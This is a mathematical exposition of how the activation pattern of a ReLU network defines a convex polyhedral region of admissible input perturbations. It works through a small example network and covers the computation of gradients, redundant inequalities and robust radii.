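# Admissible input perturbations of ReLU networks: keeping the activation pattern fixed

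## ReLU networks, activation patterns and input perturbations

A ReLU network is a neural network whose neurons apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(0, z), to a weighted sum of their inputs. Each neuron therefore either passes its sum on unchanged or outputs zero, and the network's activation pattern for an input records which of these each neuron does. A small change to the input may switch some neurons between these two states. A change that switches none of them is called an admissible perturbation. As long as the pattern stays the same, the network is an affine function (a linear function plus a constant), which is easy to reason about.

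Interest in such perturbations comes mostly from work on robustness. Alterations that people barely notice sometimes change the label an image classifier assigns. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, illustrate this with a picture of a panda that a network labels a wombat after faint noise is added. Ruling out such failures near a given input requires knowing what the network does at every nearby input. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all be tested individually, but a single affine formula that holds for all of them might be enough.

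### From the input to a predicted class

The input is a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), for instance the brightness values of an image's pixels. A feed-forward network processes it in layers, and in the basic design the neurons of each layer receive only the outputs of the layer before. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, its bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation z, and its output is h = max(0, z). For whole layers at once:

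z₁ = W₁x + b₁, h₁ = max(0, z₁), z₂ = W₂h₁ + b₂, h₂ = max(0, z₂), and so on.

The matrix W₁ has one row of weights for each neuron of the first layer, the vector b₁ contains that layer's biases, and the maximum acts on each entry separately. Layers that apply the ReLU are called hidden layers. Training determines the weights and biases, which then stay constant while only the input varies.

The output layer also computes weighted sums but applies no ReLU. It produces one number per class, called the logit, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. Many networks then convert the logits into probabilities, but the usual conversion preserves their order, so it never changes the prediction. Since only the order matters, it is often easier to work with differences between logits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the margin of a class y over a rival class j as the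 logit of y minus the logit of j. The prediction is y as long as all of these margins are positive.

Without the ReLU, none of this would need much study, because a composition of affine maps is itself affine. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, credit Hahnloser and colleagues with proposing the function in 2000 and Nair and Hinton with first applying it to neural networks in 2010. Before that, S-shaped functions such as the logistic curve were common. They also point out that results for plain layered networks also apply to other architectures. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, are a special case in which each neuron has only local connections and many neurons share weights. Extra neurons can imitate connections that skip a layer.

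### An example network

A network with two inputs and five hidden neurons is small enough to work through by hand. The symbol zᵢⱼ denotes the pre-activation of neuron j in layer i. The input of interest is x₀ = (1, 1).

| Pre-activation | Formula | Value at x₀ | State | Output h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁₁ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 | on | 1 |
| z₁₂ | x₁ − x₂ + 2 | 2 | on | 2 |
| z₁₃ | x₂ − 3 | −2 | off | 0 |
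| z₂₁ | h₁₁ − h₁₂ + 2h₁₃ + 2 | 1 | on | 1 |
| z₂₂ | h₁₁ + h₁₂ − h₁₃ − 5 | −2 | off | 0 |

The second layer takes the outputs h of the first, not its pre-activations. So z₂₁ is 1 − 2 + 2·0 + 2 = 1, with a zero where the negative z₁₃ would otherwise have entered, and z₂₂ is 1 + 2 − 0 − 5 = −2. The output layer then forms the class score

g = 2h₂₁ − h₂₂ + c,

which plays the part of a margin: the network keeps its class while g is positive. At x₀ the score is 2·1 − 0 + c = 2 + c, so c has to be greater than −2 for the prediction to start out on the positive side. Beyond that, c can stay open for now. It shifts the score, but it enters no pre-activation and has no influence on which neurons are on.

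### Activation patterns and regions

A neuron is on when its pre-activation is positive and off when it is negative. At x₀ the example network has the pattern on, on, off, on, off.

Authors differ on how to treat a pre-activation of exactly zero. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, count the neuron as off. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, give it a third sign. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) counts it as both on and off, which is the most convenient choice for studying perturbations. The neuron outputs zero either way, so the convention does not affect the network's output. Counting it as both also includes the borderline inputs in the set under study, so if a step along some direction eventually reaches a switch,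 there is a largest step that avoids it. The starting input should not itself be borderline, and x₀ is not.

Fixing the pattern makes the network affine because each ReLU then multiplies its pre-activation by a constant, which is one if the neuron is on and zero if it is off. Around x₀, for example, h₂₂ is zero and h₂₁ equals z₂₁, so the score is 2z₂₁ + c. Huchette and colleagues write the general case as Tx + t, where the matrix T and the vector t depend on the weights and biases, and on x only through the pattern. If an input and its perturbed version share a pattern, the same T and t give the output for both.

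An activation region is the set of all inputs that share an activation pattern. The admissible set of an input is the set of all its admissible perturbations. Adding the input to each of these perturbations gives the activation region that contains the input.

Researchers first studied these regions to measure how complicated a function a network can express. In 2014 Pascanu and colleagues, and separately Montúfar and colleagues, used the number of linear pieces in the network's function as the measure, and many later papers worked on counting the pieces. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, instead studied the one region that contains a given input and used its boundaries to derive guarantees about the prediction there.

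Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in common use. Some are based on the states of the neurons, others only on the function that the network computes. One of their examples, a network with two inputs and six hidden neurons, has seven activation regions, two of which have zero area, but its function, max(−y, min(0, −x)), has only three affine pieces. Some neurons in that network switch without changing the formula for the output. Admissible sets are defined by the states of the neurons, so they can be smaller than the piece of input space on which the output follows one formula. This makes them conservative for robustness, sometimes excessively so.

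### Perturbations and the robust radius

A perturbation is a vector δ added to the input x₀, giving x₀ + δ. A norm measures its size, and three norms are common. The ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, the ℓ₂ norm is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squares), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value. For δ = (0.3, −0.4), these are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. The perturbations of norm at most r form a ball of radius r, which in the plane is a diamond for ℓ₁, a disc for ℓ₂ and a square for ℓ∞.

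The choice of norm matters much more with many inputs than with two, so a statement about robustness means little unless it specifies the norm. For example, if every pixel of a 28-by-28 image changes by 0.1, the perturbation has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1, an ℓ₂ norm of 2.8 and an ℓ₁ norm of 78.4.

The robust radius of an input x is the size of the smallest perturbation δ that changes the predicted class. Croce and colleagues formulate it as minimising the norm of δ subject to some other class having a logit at x + δ at least as large as that of the original class. They also allow a constraint on x + δ, since image pixels must stay between 0 and 1. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) treats this radius as the distance from the input to the decision boundary, where two classes tie.

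This definition requires only that the prediction change, not that it become wrong. Petersen and Zech have a stricter definition of an adversarial example: the classifier must be right about the original input and wrong about the altered one, and the true class, the one a person would assign, must stay the same. The difference hardly matters for invisible perturbations, but a large enough perturbation can turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another, in which case a changed prediction is not an error.

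Whether a perturbation switches a neuron does not determine whether it changes the class, as two perturbations of the example network show. The perturbation δ = (0.3, −0.4) gives the input (1.3, 0.6) and the pre-activations 0.9, 2.7, −2.4, 0.2 and −1.4. No sign has changed, so the perturbation is admissible, but the score drops from 2 + c to 0.4 + c. The class therefore changes if c lies between −2 and −0.4. The perturbation δ = (0, −0.75) gives the input (1, 0.25) and the pre-activations 0.25, 2.75, −2.75, −0.5 and −2. This switches off the first neuron of the second layer and lowers the score to c, but the class stays the same if c is positive.

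### Attacks and certificates

Attacks and certificates can bound a robust radius that we cannot compute exactly. An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the class. If it finds one, the robust radius is at most that perturbation's norm. For example, with c = −1, the vector (0.3, −0.4) proves that the ℓ₂ robust radius of x₀ is at most 0.5. A failed attack gives no bound, because a better search might have succeeded. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a stated set changes the class. If the set is a ball of radius r, the robust radius is at least r.

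Croce and colleagues recall that many proposed defences of neural networks looked sound until somebody found an attack that worked. In their experiments, by contrast, networks trained on attacked inputs, a standard defence, were often impossible to certify. Such a network may well be robust, but if attacks fail to break it and certificates fail to cover it, neither method settles the question.

Computing the radius exactly would close the gap, but the problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. The difficulty comes from neurons that can switch between on and off. For a given ball around an input, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) sorts the neurons into those that are on for every input in the ball, those that are off for every input in it, and those that could be either,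 which are called unstable. With k unstable neurons, there are up to 2ᵏ patterns to consider, each with its own affine formula. A ball with no unstable neurons lies inside a single activation region, so one formula covers all of it.

### The question

A half-space is the set of points that satisfy one linear inequality. In the plane, it consists of a line and everything on one side of it. A polyhedron is the intersection of finitely many half-spaces. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points, and every polyhedron is convex. A linear program is the problem of minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities, and known algorithms solve it in polynomial time.

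For the example network, we want to know which changes to x₀ = (1, 1) switch none of the five neurons, and what we can prove from them about the predicted class. The first layer's pre-activations are affine in x₁ and x₂, so each of its three neurons keeps its state on one side of a straight line. The second layer is harder to analyze because z₂₁ and z₂₂ depend on the input only through the outputs of first-layer neurons, which may themselves switch.

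## How fixed signs become linear inequalities

Imposing the signs one layer at a time removes this difficulty. Suppose a perturbation leaves z₁₁ and z₁₂ positive and z₁₃ negative, as they are at x₀. Then h₁₁ = z₁₁, h₁₂ = z₁₂ and h₁₃ = 0, and substituting these into the second layer gives

z₂₁ = (x₁ + x₂ − 1) − (x₁ − x₂ + 2) + 2 = 2x₂ − 1,

z₂₂ = (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + (x₁ − x₂ + 2) − 5 = 2x₁ − 4.

Both are affine in the input, so each keeps its sign on one side of a straight line, as the first-layer neurons do. The same substitution works for a network of any depth.

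### The derivation

If the activation pattern of an input x is held fixed, each ReLU multiplies its pre-activation by a constant, 1 or 0. The first layer's pre-activations are affine in the input. Multiplying them by constants, taking weighted sums and adding biases keeps them affine, so the second layer's pre-activations are also affine in the input. The same argument applies to every later hidden layer.

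Under the fixed pattern, neuron i therefore has the pre-activation zᵢ + aᵢ·δ at the perturbed input x + δ. Here zᵢ is its value at x, and the vector aᵢ is its gradient, which lists how fast the pre-activation changes with each input. The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Let sᵢ be 1 if the neuron is on at x and −1 if it is off. The condition for keeping its state is

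sᵢ(zᵢ + aᵢ·δ) ≥ 0.

Every hidden neuron contributes one such inequality. The output layer contributes none, because it has no ReLU. The admissible set consists of the perturbations δ that satisfy all the inequalities.

The matrix form handles a whole layer together. Let Dₖ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each on neuron of layer k and a 0 for each off neuron, and let Sₖ be the diagonal matrix of the signs sᵢ. Starting from A₁ = W₁, compute

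Aₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁DₖAₖ.

The rows of Aₖ are the gradients of layer k's pre-activations with respect to the input. The layer's inequalities are Sₖ(zₖ + Aₖδ) ≥ 0, where zₖ contains the pre-activations at x. The biases affect these inequalities only through zₖ and the activation pattern. In the example network, D₁ has the diagonal 1, 1, 0, and the rows of W₂D₁W₁ are (0, 2) and (2, 0), the same coefficients found above by substitution.

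Several groups published this system within a few years of one another. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), the earliest of them, used it in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* to confine a search for adversarial examples to the region where the network is affine. The matrix form above follows *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018), whose attack solves such a search in many regions, one after another. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) states each inequality using the neuron's gradient, which ordinary backpropagation can compute. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) proves the result by induction. The proof cuts the network off after a hidden layer's weighted sums and treats those sums as the outputs of a shorter network,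 whose affine formula gives the next batch of inequalities.

This system of inequalities has since become standard, including outside work on robustness. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) states as a lemma that every activation region is a convex polyhedron, and uses it to detect inputs unlike the training data. In *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), the inequalities appear as an H-representation, the usual name for the description of a polyhedron by its half-spaces. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) calls them "projected inequalities" because they map the hyperplanes of every layer back to the input space.

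### The pentagon

For x₀ = (1, 1) the five neurons give five inequalities.

| Neuron | zᵢ at x₀ | Gradient aᵢ | sᵢ | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁₁ | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ −1 |
| z₁₂ | 2 | (1, −1) | 1 | δ₁ − δ₂ ≥ −2 |
| z₁₃ | −2 | (0, 1) | −1 | δ₂ ≤ 2 |
| z₂₁ | 1 | (0, 2) | 1 | δ₂ ≥ −1/2 |
| z₂₂ | −2 | (2, 0) | −1 | δ₁ ≤ 1 |

The last row, for instance, comes from −(−2 + 2δ₁) ≥ 0. Together the inequalities describe a pentagon with vertices (−0.5, −0.5), (1, −0.5), (1, 2), (0, 2) and (−1.5, 0.5). Each neuron gives one edge: z₂₁ the lower edge, z₂₂ the right edge, z₁₃ the upper edge, and z₁₂ and z₁₁ the two slanted edges on the left. Adding x₀ to every point gives the activation region, whose vertices are (0.5, 0.5), (2, 0.5), (2, 3), (1, 3) and (−0.5, 1.5).

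The inequalities correctly classify the two perturbations tried earlier: (0.3, −0.4) satisfies all five, and (0, −0.75) violates only δ₂ ≥ −1/2, the inequality for the neuron it switches off. The unperturbed input, δ = (0, 0), is well off-centre, since δ₂ can increase by 2 but decrease by only 0.5.

### Convexity

Suppose δ and δ′ both satisfy the inequality of neuron i, and let t lie between 0 and 1. At tδ + (1 − t)δ′ the left-hand side equals t times its value at δ plus (1 − t) times its value at δ′, so it cannot be negative. This holds for every neuron, so the whole segment between any two admissible perturbations is admissible, and the set is convex.

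One special case is δ′ = 0, which is always admissible. In this case, if a perturbation δ switches no neuron, neither does any shorter step in the same direction. Lee and colleagues point out that it is therefore enough to test the far end of a step. It also follows that a straight path that has left the region never re-enters it. By the same reasoning, if all corners of a polygon are admissible, so is everything inside it.

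### Why bent boundaries do no harm

The pre-activation z₂₁ is not an affine function of the input over the whole input space. In the example, it is zero along two rays that meet at (0.5, 0.5), rather than along a single line. One ray runs to the right along x₂ = 0.5, where z₂₁ = 2x₂ − 1. The other runs down to the left along x₁ = x₂, because the first neuron is off where x₁ + x₂ < 1 and z₂₁ follows a different formula there.

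Deeper neurons in general have such boundaries. In *Deep ReLU Programming*, Hinz and van de Geer (2021) give the example of the set where max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₁ + x₂) equals 1, which has two kinks. Gaines and Bi note that in larger networks the boundary of a single neuron can cross itself or fall into separate pieces. In *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) observe that a neuron's boundary changes direction only where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer.

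No earlier neuron switches inside an activation region, so a neuron's boundary cannot bend there. It follows that x + δ has the recorded pattern if and only if δ satisfies every inequality. If the pattern is unchanged, the affine formulas give the true pre-activations, which have the right signs, so the inequalities hold. Conversely, if all the inequalities hold, the first layer is in its recorded state, because the first-layer formulas are exact at every input. This makes the second-layer formulas exact at x + δ, so the second layer is in its recorded state too, and the argument continues to the last hidden layer. Hinz and van de Geer prove the statement in full, including the case where pre-activations are zero. They call the true values "objective" and the values under an imposed pattern "subjective", and show that the two coincide whenever the subjective values have the signs the imposed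 pattern requires.

Outside the region, the formulas can miss a switch or indicate one that did not happen. At the input (1, −3), the formula for z₂₂ gives 2·1 − 4 = −2, which would mean the neuron is still off, but the network computes 0 + 6 − 0 − 5 = 1, so the neuron is on. At (−1, 0.25), the formula for z₂₁ gives −0.5, which would mean the neuron has switched off, but the true value is 1.25. Neither error affects the admissible set, because z₁₁ is negative at both inputs and its inequality already excludes them. However, the second-layer inequalities are reliable only where the first-layer inequalities also hold.

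Convexity also depends on the complete system. The inputs that keep all five neurons in their states form a convex set, but the set is no longer convex if we require only that z₂₁ be on. The pre-activation of z₂₁ is 0.1 at (0, 0.1) and 0.2 at (1, 0.6), but it is −0.15 at the midpoint (0.5, 0.35), where the first neuron is off.

### Ties, impossible patterns and redundant inequalities

A pre-activation of zero counts as both on and off, so the inequalities above are not strict, and neighbouring activation regions share their edges. For example, the perturbation (1, 0) gives the input (2, 1), where z₂₂ is zero, so this input belongs to the regions on both sides.

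Singla and Feizi count a zero pre-activation only as on, whereas Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, count it as off. Either convention makes some inequalities strict, so a region loses part of its boundary. Alexandr and Montúfar (2025), in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, deliberately mix strict and non-strict inequalities so that every input belongs to exactly one region.

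*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) shows that, under the closed convention, two regions overlap only where every neuron on which their patterns differ has a pre-activation of zero. Both affine formulas therefore give the same output on the overlap.

The region of a pattern computed from an actual input contains at least that input, but an arbitrarily chosen pattern may have an empty region. The example network has 2⁵ = 32 conceivable on/off patterns, but if all three first-layer neurons are off, z₂₁ equals its bias of 2, so its neuron must be on. Sattelberg and colleagues find a similar case in a network with two hidden neurons, where one of the four patterns would require the sum of the inputs to be at least 0 and at most −1.

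Even for a possible pattern, many of the inequalities may already be implied by the others. In the example, the input (−3, 0) switches off the whole first layer. Both second-layer pre-activations are then constant, at 2 and −5, so their inequalities exclude no inputs. Three inequalities are left to bound the region. In a small network that Bastani and colleagues use as an illustration, only two of the eight hidden neurons bound the region around the chosen input.

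The inequalities that matter in a region are those that define its facets, the flat pieces of its boundary (edges, in the plane). Gaines and Bi prove that, for all choices of weights except a set of measure zero, the average number of facets over all activation regions is at most twice the number of inputs, whatever the network's width and depth. For 28-by-28 images, this bound is 1,568. They also trained networks with four inputs and four hidden layers of 16 neurons, where every region has 64 inequalities, and found an average of 7.85 facets.

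However, the bound applies to the average over all regions, while robustness mainly concerns regions that contain real data. In the same authors' experiments on two image datasets and one dataset of house prices, regions containing training points tended to have more facets than the bound on the average. The pentagon's five facets also exceed the corresponding bound of four for two inputs. A linear program can test whether a particular inequality is redundant by maximising its violation while satisfying all the others. If no violation is possible, the inequality can be removed.

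### Limits on the input and other kinds of layers

Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, which adds two inequalities for each entry of x + δ. Croce and Hein intersect the region with the box these limits define, and the result is still a convex polyhedron. The limits can make neuron inequalities redundant. Suppose both inputs in the example had to stay between 0 and 2, so δ₁ and δ₂ had to lie between −1 and 1. The inequality for z₁₃ would then have no effect, since δ₂ could not reach 2, and the boundary of the inequality for z₁₂ would touch the remaining set only at the corner (−1, 1).

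The derivation requires only that each layer become affine once finitely many choices are fixed, so it extends well beyond plain layered networks.

The method applies unchanged to convolutional layers, which are a special case of plain layers. A residual link adds the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. Both outputs are affine functions, so their sum is too. Lee and colleagues also apply the method to recurrent networks, which use the same weights at every step of a sequence. Each neuron in these networks has a separate state, and hence a separate inequality, at each step.

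The leaky ReLU multiplies negative pre-activations by a small positive slope instead of zero. This slope replaces the 0 in the matrix Dₖ, while the sign conditions keep their form. Off neurons now influence later layers, which can move the edges of the admissible set. With a slope of 0.1 in the example, h₁₃ becomes 0.1(x₂ − 3) and z₂₁ becomes 2.2x₂ − 1.6, so the lower edge rises from δ₂ = −0.5 to about −0.27.

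Max-pooling, common in image networks, passes on the largest value in a group. Fixing which member of a group of m values is largest takes m − 1 inequalities, each comparing the largest value with one of the others. If pooling follows a ReLU and the whole group is off, all the values are zero and the comparisons hold automatically. Average pooling is linear, so it adds no inequalities.

### Networks without biases

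If every bias is zero, the constant terms disappear. Under a fixed pattern, neuron i then has the pre-activation aᵢ·x, and its condition at an input x is sᵢ(aᵢ·x) ≥ 0. Multiplying x by a non-negative number λ multiplies the left-hand side by λ, so the condition still holds. Every activation region of a bias-free network is therefore a cone, meaning that if it contains an input, it contains the entire ray from the origin through that input. Finkel and colleagues derive the cone property from the fact that all the pre-activations and the output scale with the input.

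Without biases, the example network has all five neurons on at the input (2, 1). Their inequalities are x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, 4x₂ ≥ 0 and 2x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. The second and third imply the rest, so the region is the wedge 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ x₁, between the horizontal axis and the diagonal. The old input (1, 1) now lies on the edge of this region, with a tie at the second neuron.

In a bias-free network, a step of any length in the direction of the input itself is therefore admissible. If zero stands for black, brightening or dimming an image by a constant factor switches no neuron. The logits all change by the same factor, so the predicted class stays the same. Biases break this scaling. Fu (2025), in *Toric Geometry of ReLU Neural Networks*, contrasts the single fan of cones around the origin in the bias-free case with the shifted polyhedra that biases produce. The pentagon is bounded in every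 direction, so it could not occur without biases.

### Keeping the hidden values as variables

Substitution has so far eliminated the hidden values, leaving only δ, but they can also be kept as variables. The example network then has twelve variables: the two inputs, the five pre-activations z and the five hidden outputs h. Five equations define the pre-activations using the original weights and biases. Five more set h = z for each on neuron and h = 0 for each off neuron. The five sign conditions require z ≥ 0 for each on neuron and z ≤ 0 for each off neuron.

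These fifteen conditions describe a polyhedron in twelve dimensions. Gokavarapu obtains the activation region by projecting this polyhedron onto the input coordinates, which here keeps x₁ and x₂ and drops the other ten variables. A projection of a polyhedron is always a polyhedron. The general method for computing one, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, removes a variable by combining inequalities in pairs, and the number of inequalities can grow rapidly. Here substitution is enough, because the equations determine every hidden value from the input. It removes all ten variables and leaves exactly the five inequalities of the pentagon.

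The version in δ alone is compact and shows the geometry directly, including how far each edge is from the input. But its gradients come from products of weight matrices, which usually have few zeros even if each layer is a convolution, whose matrix has very many. The longer version uses the weight matrices themselves, so it keeps their zeros. Only the longer version can also express a network whose activation pattern is not yet fixed.

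Bastani and colleagues start from that open case. They describe each ReLU by an "or" condition, in which either z ≤ 0 and h = 0, or z ≥ 0 and h = z. Joining convex conditions by "and" gives a convex set, but joining them by "or" may not. For example, the set of points with x ≥ 0 or y ≥ 0 is not convex, because it contains (−2, 1) and (1, −2) but not their midpoint (−0.5, −0.5). For each neuron they therefore keep only the alternative that the given input satisfies. Each choice can only shrink the set of solutions, and once every neuron has been treated this way, no "or" remains and a linear program can handle the resulting system.

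Sign errors are easy to make in both versions, and some appear in published formulas. Bastani and colleagues describe the ReLU itself correctly, but their displayed rule for choosing an alternative swaps the two equations for h. Gaines and Bi print their final system with "≤ 0", but their convention of +1 for an on neuron requires "≥ 0". Substituting the unperturbed input reveals both errors, because that input must satisfy every condition.

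## Computing the set and measuring its size

A network with N hidden neurons and d inputs has N inequalities of the form sᵢ(zᵢ + aᵢ·δ) ≥ 0. Evaluating the network once at x gives every pre-activation zᵢ and every sign sᵢ. The gradients aᵢ take more memory, because there are N of them with d entries each. For 1,200 hidden neurons and 28-by-28 images, they contain 940,800 numbers, or about 4 megabytes. For a million hidden neurons and 299-by-299 colour images, which have 268,203 inputs, they would take about a terabyte.

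### Computing the gradients

Backpropagation computes the gradient of one neuron per backward pass, so N neurons need N passes. The recursion Aₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁DₖAₖ computes the gradients for a whole layer at once. It suits fully connected layers, but Lee and colleagues point out that it is inefficient for convolutional ones, because it requires writing out each convolution as a full matrix.

Their own method uses only forward passes. They first evaluate the network at x to find its activation pattern, then freeze every neuron in its recorded state, which makes the whole network affine. Raising one input of an affine function from 0 to 1 changes the output by that input's coefficient, so they evaluate the frozen network at the zero vector and at each of the d vectors that have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting the pre-activations at the zero vector from the others gives all N gradients.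 This takes d + 1 forward passes, and a graphics processor (GPU) can run many of them at once.

For the example network, frozen in its pattern at x₀, three passes are enough:

| Input | z₁₁ | z₁₂ | z₁₃ | z₂₁ | z₂₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 | 2 | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 3 | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4 |

Subtracting the first row from the second gives 1, 1, 0, 0, 2, the first entries of the five gradients. Subtracting the first row from the third gives 1, −1, 1, 2, 0, the second entries. Without the freezing, the result would be wrong, because at (0, 0) the original network sets h₁₁ to zero, which makes z₂₁ 0 instead of −1.

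Lee and colleagues compare operation counts, assuming that parallel work adds nothing to the count and that multiplying a whole batch by a weight matrix is one operation. For M hidden layers with Nᵢ neurons in layer i, their method takes 2M operations, and separate backpropagation for every neuron takes the sum of 2iNᵢ over all layers. With four layers of 300 neurons, the counts are 8 and 6,000. The measured gain was much smaller. In 2019 timings on a network of this size, a training step that used all the gradients took 312 milliseconds with backpropagation and 27 with forward passes, while an ordinary training step took 1.3. Software libraries can now batch backward passes as well, so the better choice depends largely on whether the network has more neurons or more inputs.

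If we need only the lengths of the gradients, memory is not a serious obstacle, because we can run the passes in batches and store only a running total of the squared gradient entries for each neuron. Computing time is harder to reduce. Lee and colleagues did not measure region sizes for their 18-layer network on 299-by-299 colour images because they considered the computation too demanding without a cluster of GPUs.

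The sum of the squared gradient lengths over all neurons can also be split up by input, so to train that network they estimated it from a sample of the inputs. They picked d′ inputs at random, added up the squared gradient entries for these alone, and multiplied by d/d′. This estimate is unbiased (correct on average). In the example, the full sum is 2 + 2 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 13. Sampling only x₁ gives 2·(1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 4) = 12, and sampling only x₂ gives 2·(1 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 0) = 14. With 3 of 784 inputs, a training step on the smaller network took 3 milliseconds, and the results were comparable to those with the full sum.

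However, the estimate is unreliable for individual neurons. If the sample contains only x₁, the gradient of z₂₁ appears to be zero instead of (0, 2), as if no perturbation could switch that neuron. In fact, no other neuron in the example is closer to switching.

### Finding redundant inequalities

The linear program that tests inequality k for redundancy minimises sₖ(zₖ + aₖ·δ) subject to all the other inequalities. Inequality k is needed only if the minimum is negative. The expression can sometimes decrease without limit, so Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, also require it to be at least −1. Because the set is convex, this condition never changes the result of the test.

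Suppose again that both inputs of the example have to stay between 0 and 2. For z₁₃, the minimum of 2 − δ₂ is 1, which confirms that its inequality is redundant. For z₂₁, the minimum of 1 + 2δ₂ is −1, so its inequality has to stay. The inequality for z₂₂, δ₁ ≤ 1, now coincides with the limit x₁ ≤ 2. Either of these two is redundant while the other is present, but removing both would enlarge the set. It is therefore safest to run the tests one at a time, as Zhang and Wu do, and drop each redundant inequality before the next test.

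A large network needs thousands of these tests for a single region. Zhang and Wu's main network had 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each. With one inequality per neuron, plus the upper and lower limits on each pixel, each region has 4,640 inequalities. Zhang and Wu kept all of these inequalities when they compared the directions of the hyperplanes, because removing the redundant ones took too long.

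Many calculations don't require removing the redundant inequalities. To solve a single linear program over the region, a solver can start with a few inequalities and add others only when its current solution violates them. Bastani and colleagues made their search for adversarial examples about ten times faster by solving its linear program this way.

### The largest ball around the input

The neuron distance of neuron i is the smallest norm of any δ for which zᵢ + aᵢ·δ = 0. A formula for it follows from Hölder's inequality, which states that

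|a·δ| ≤ ‖a‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The exponent q is the dual of p. The dual of 2 is 2, and 1 and ∞ are duals of each other. For the pre-activation to reach zero, aᵢ·δ must equal −zᵢ, so the ℓₚ norm of δ must be at least |zᵢ| / ‖aᵢ‖_q. Some perturbation always attains this minimum. For the ℓ₂ norm, that perturbation is parallel to the gradient aᵢ. For the ℓ₁ norm, it changes only the input with the largest gradient entry in absolute value. For the ℓ∞ norm, it changes every input by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient entry.

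A ball of radius r around the input lies inside the activation region exactly when r is no larger than any neuron distance. If r meets this condition, every δ in the ball satisfies |aᵢ·δ| ≤ r‖aᵢ‖_q ≤ |zᵢ| for every neuron, so no pre-activation changes sign. If r exceeds some neuron's distance, the ball extends past that neuron's hyperplane. The radius of the largest ball is therefore

r = minᵢ |zᵢ| / ‖aᵢ‖_q.

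A neuron whose gradient is zero can't switch inside the region, so its distance counts as infinite. Lee and colleagues prove the formula for the ℓ₂ norm and note that Croce and colleagues found the general version at the same time.

| Neuron | ℓ₁ distance | ℓ₂ distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁₁ | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| z₁₂ | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| z₁₃ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| z₂₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| z₂₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

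In the example, the radius happens to be 0.5 in all three norms. The disc and the diamond touch only the lower edge of the pentagon. The square's whole lower side lies on that edge, and its lower left corner is the vertex (−0.5, −0.5), where the edges of z₂₁ and z₁₁ meet. With many inputs, the radii can differ greatly. For 784 inputs, the ℓ∞ radius can be as small as 1/28 of the ℓ₂ radius, and the ℓ₁ radius can be as large as 28 times the ℓ₂ radius.

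Redundant inequalities do not affect the result. A ball inside the region is also inside every half-space that contains the region, so the hyperplane of a redundant inequality is never closer than the nearest facet.

The formula also avoids the need to test corners. The admissible set is convex, so an ℓ₁ ball is admissible if all 2d of its corners are. Lee and colleagues use this fact to find the ℓ₁ radius with a binary search along each axis, without gradients. An ℓ∞ ball has 2ᵈ corners, too many to test, but the formula gives its radius as easily as it does for the other balls.

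The radius calculation should leave out the limits on pixel values. Images of digits have many pixels that are exactly zero, so they lie on the boundary of the box of permitted images. If the limits counted as facets, the radius would be zero. Leaving them out is harmless because inputs outside the limits never occur.

### Other measures of size

The radius around the input can be small just because the input is near an edge. The largest ball anywhere in the region measures the region itself, and its centre is called the Chebyshev centre. To find it, we maximise r over all centres c and radii r that satisfy

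sᵢ(zᵢ + aᵢ·c) ≥ r‖aᵢ‖_q for every neuron i.

The norms of the gradients are constants, so this is a linear program with d + 1 variables. In the example, the largest disc is centred at about δ = (−0.03, 0.53) and touches the edges of z₁₂, z₂₁ and z₂₂. Its radius is about 1.03, more than twice that of the disc around x₀. No input in the region can have a larger ball around it, but a particular input may have a much smaller one.

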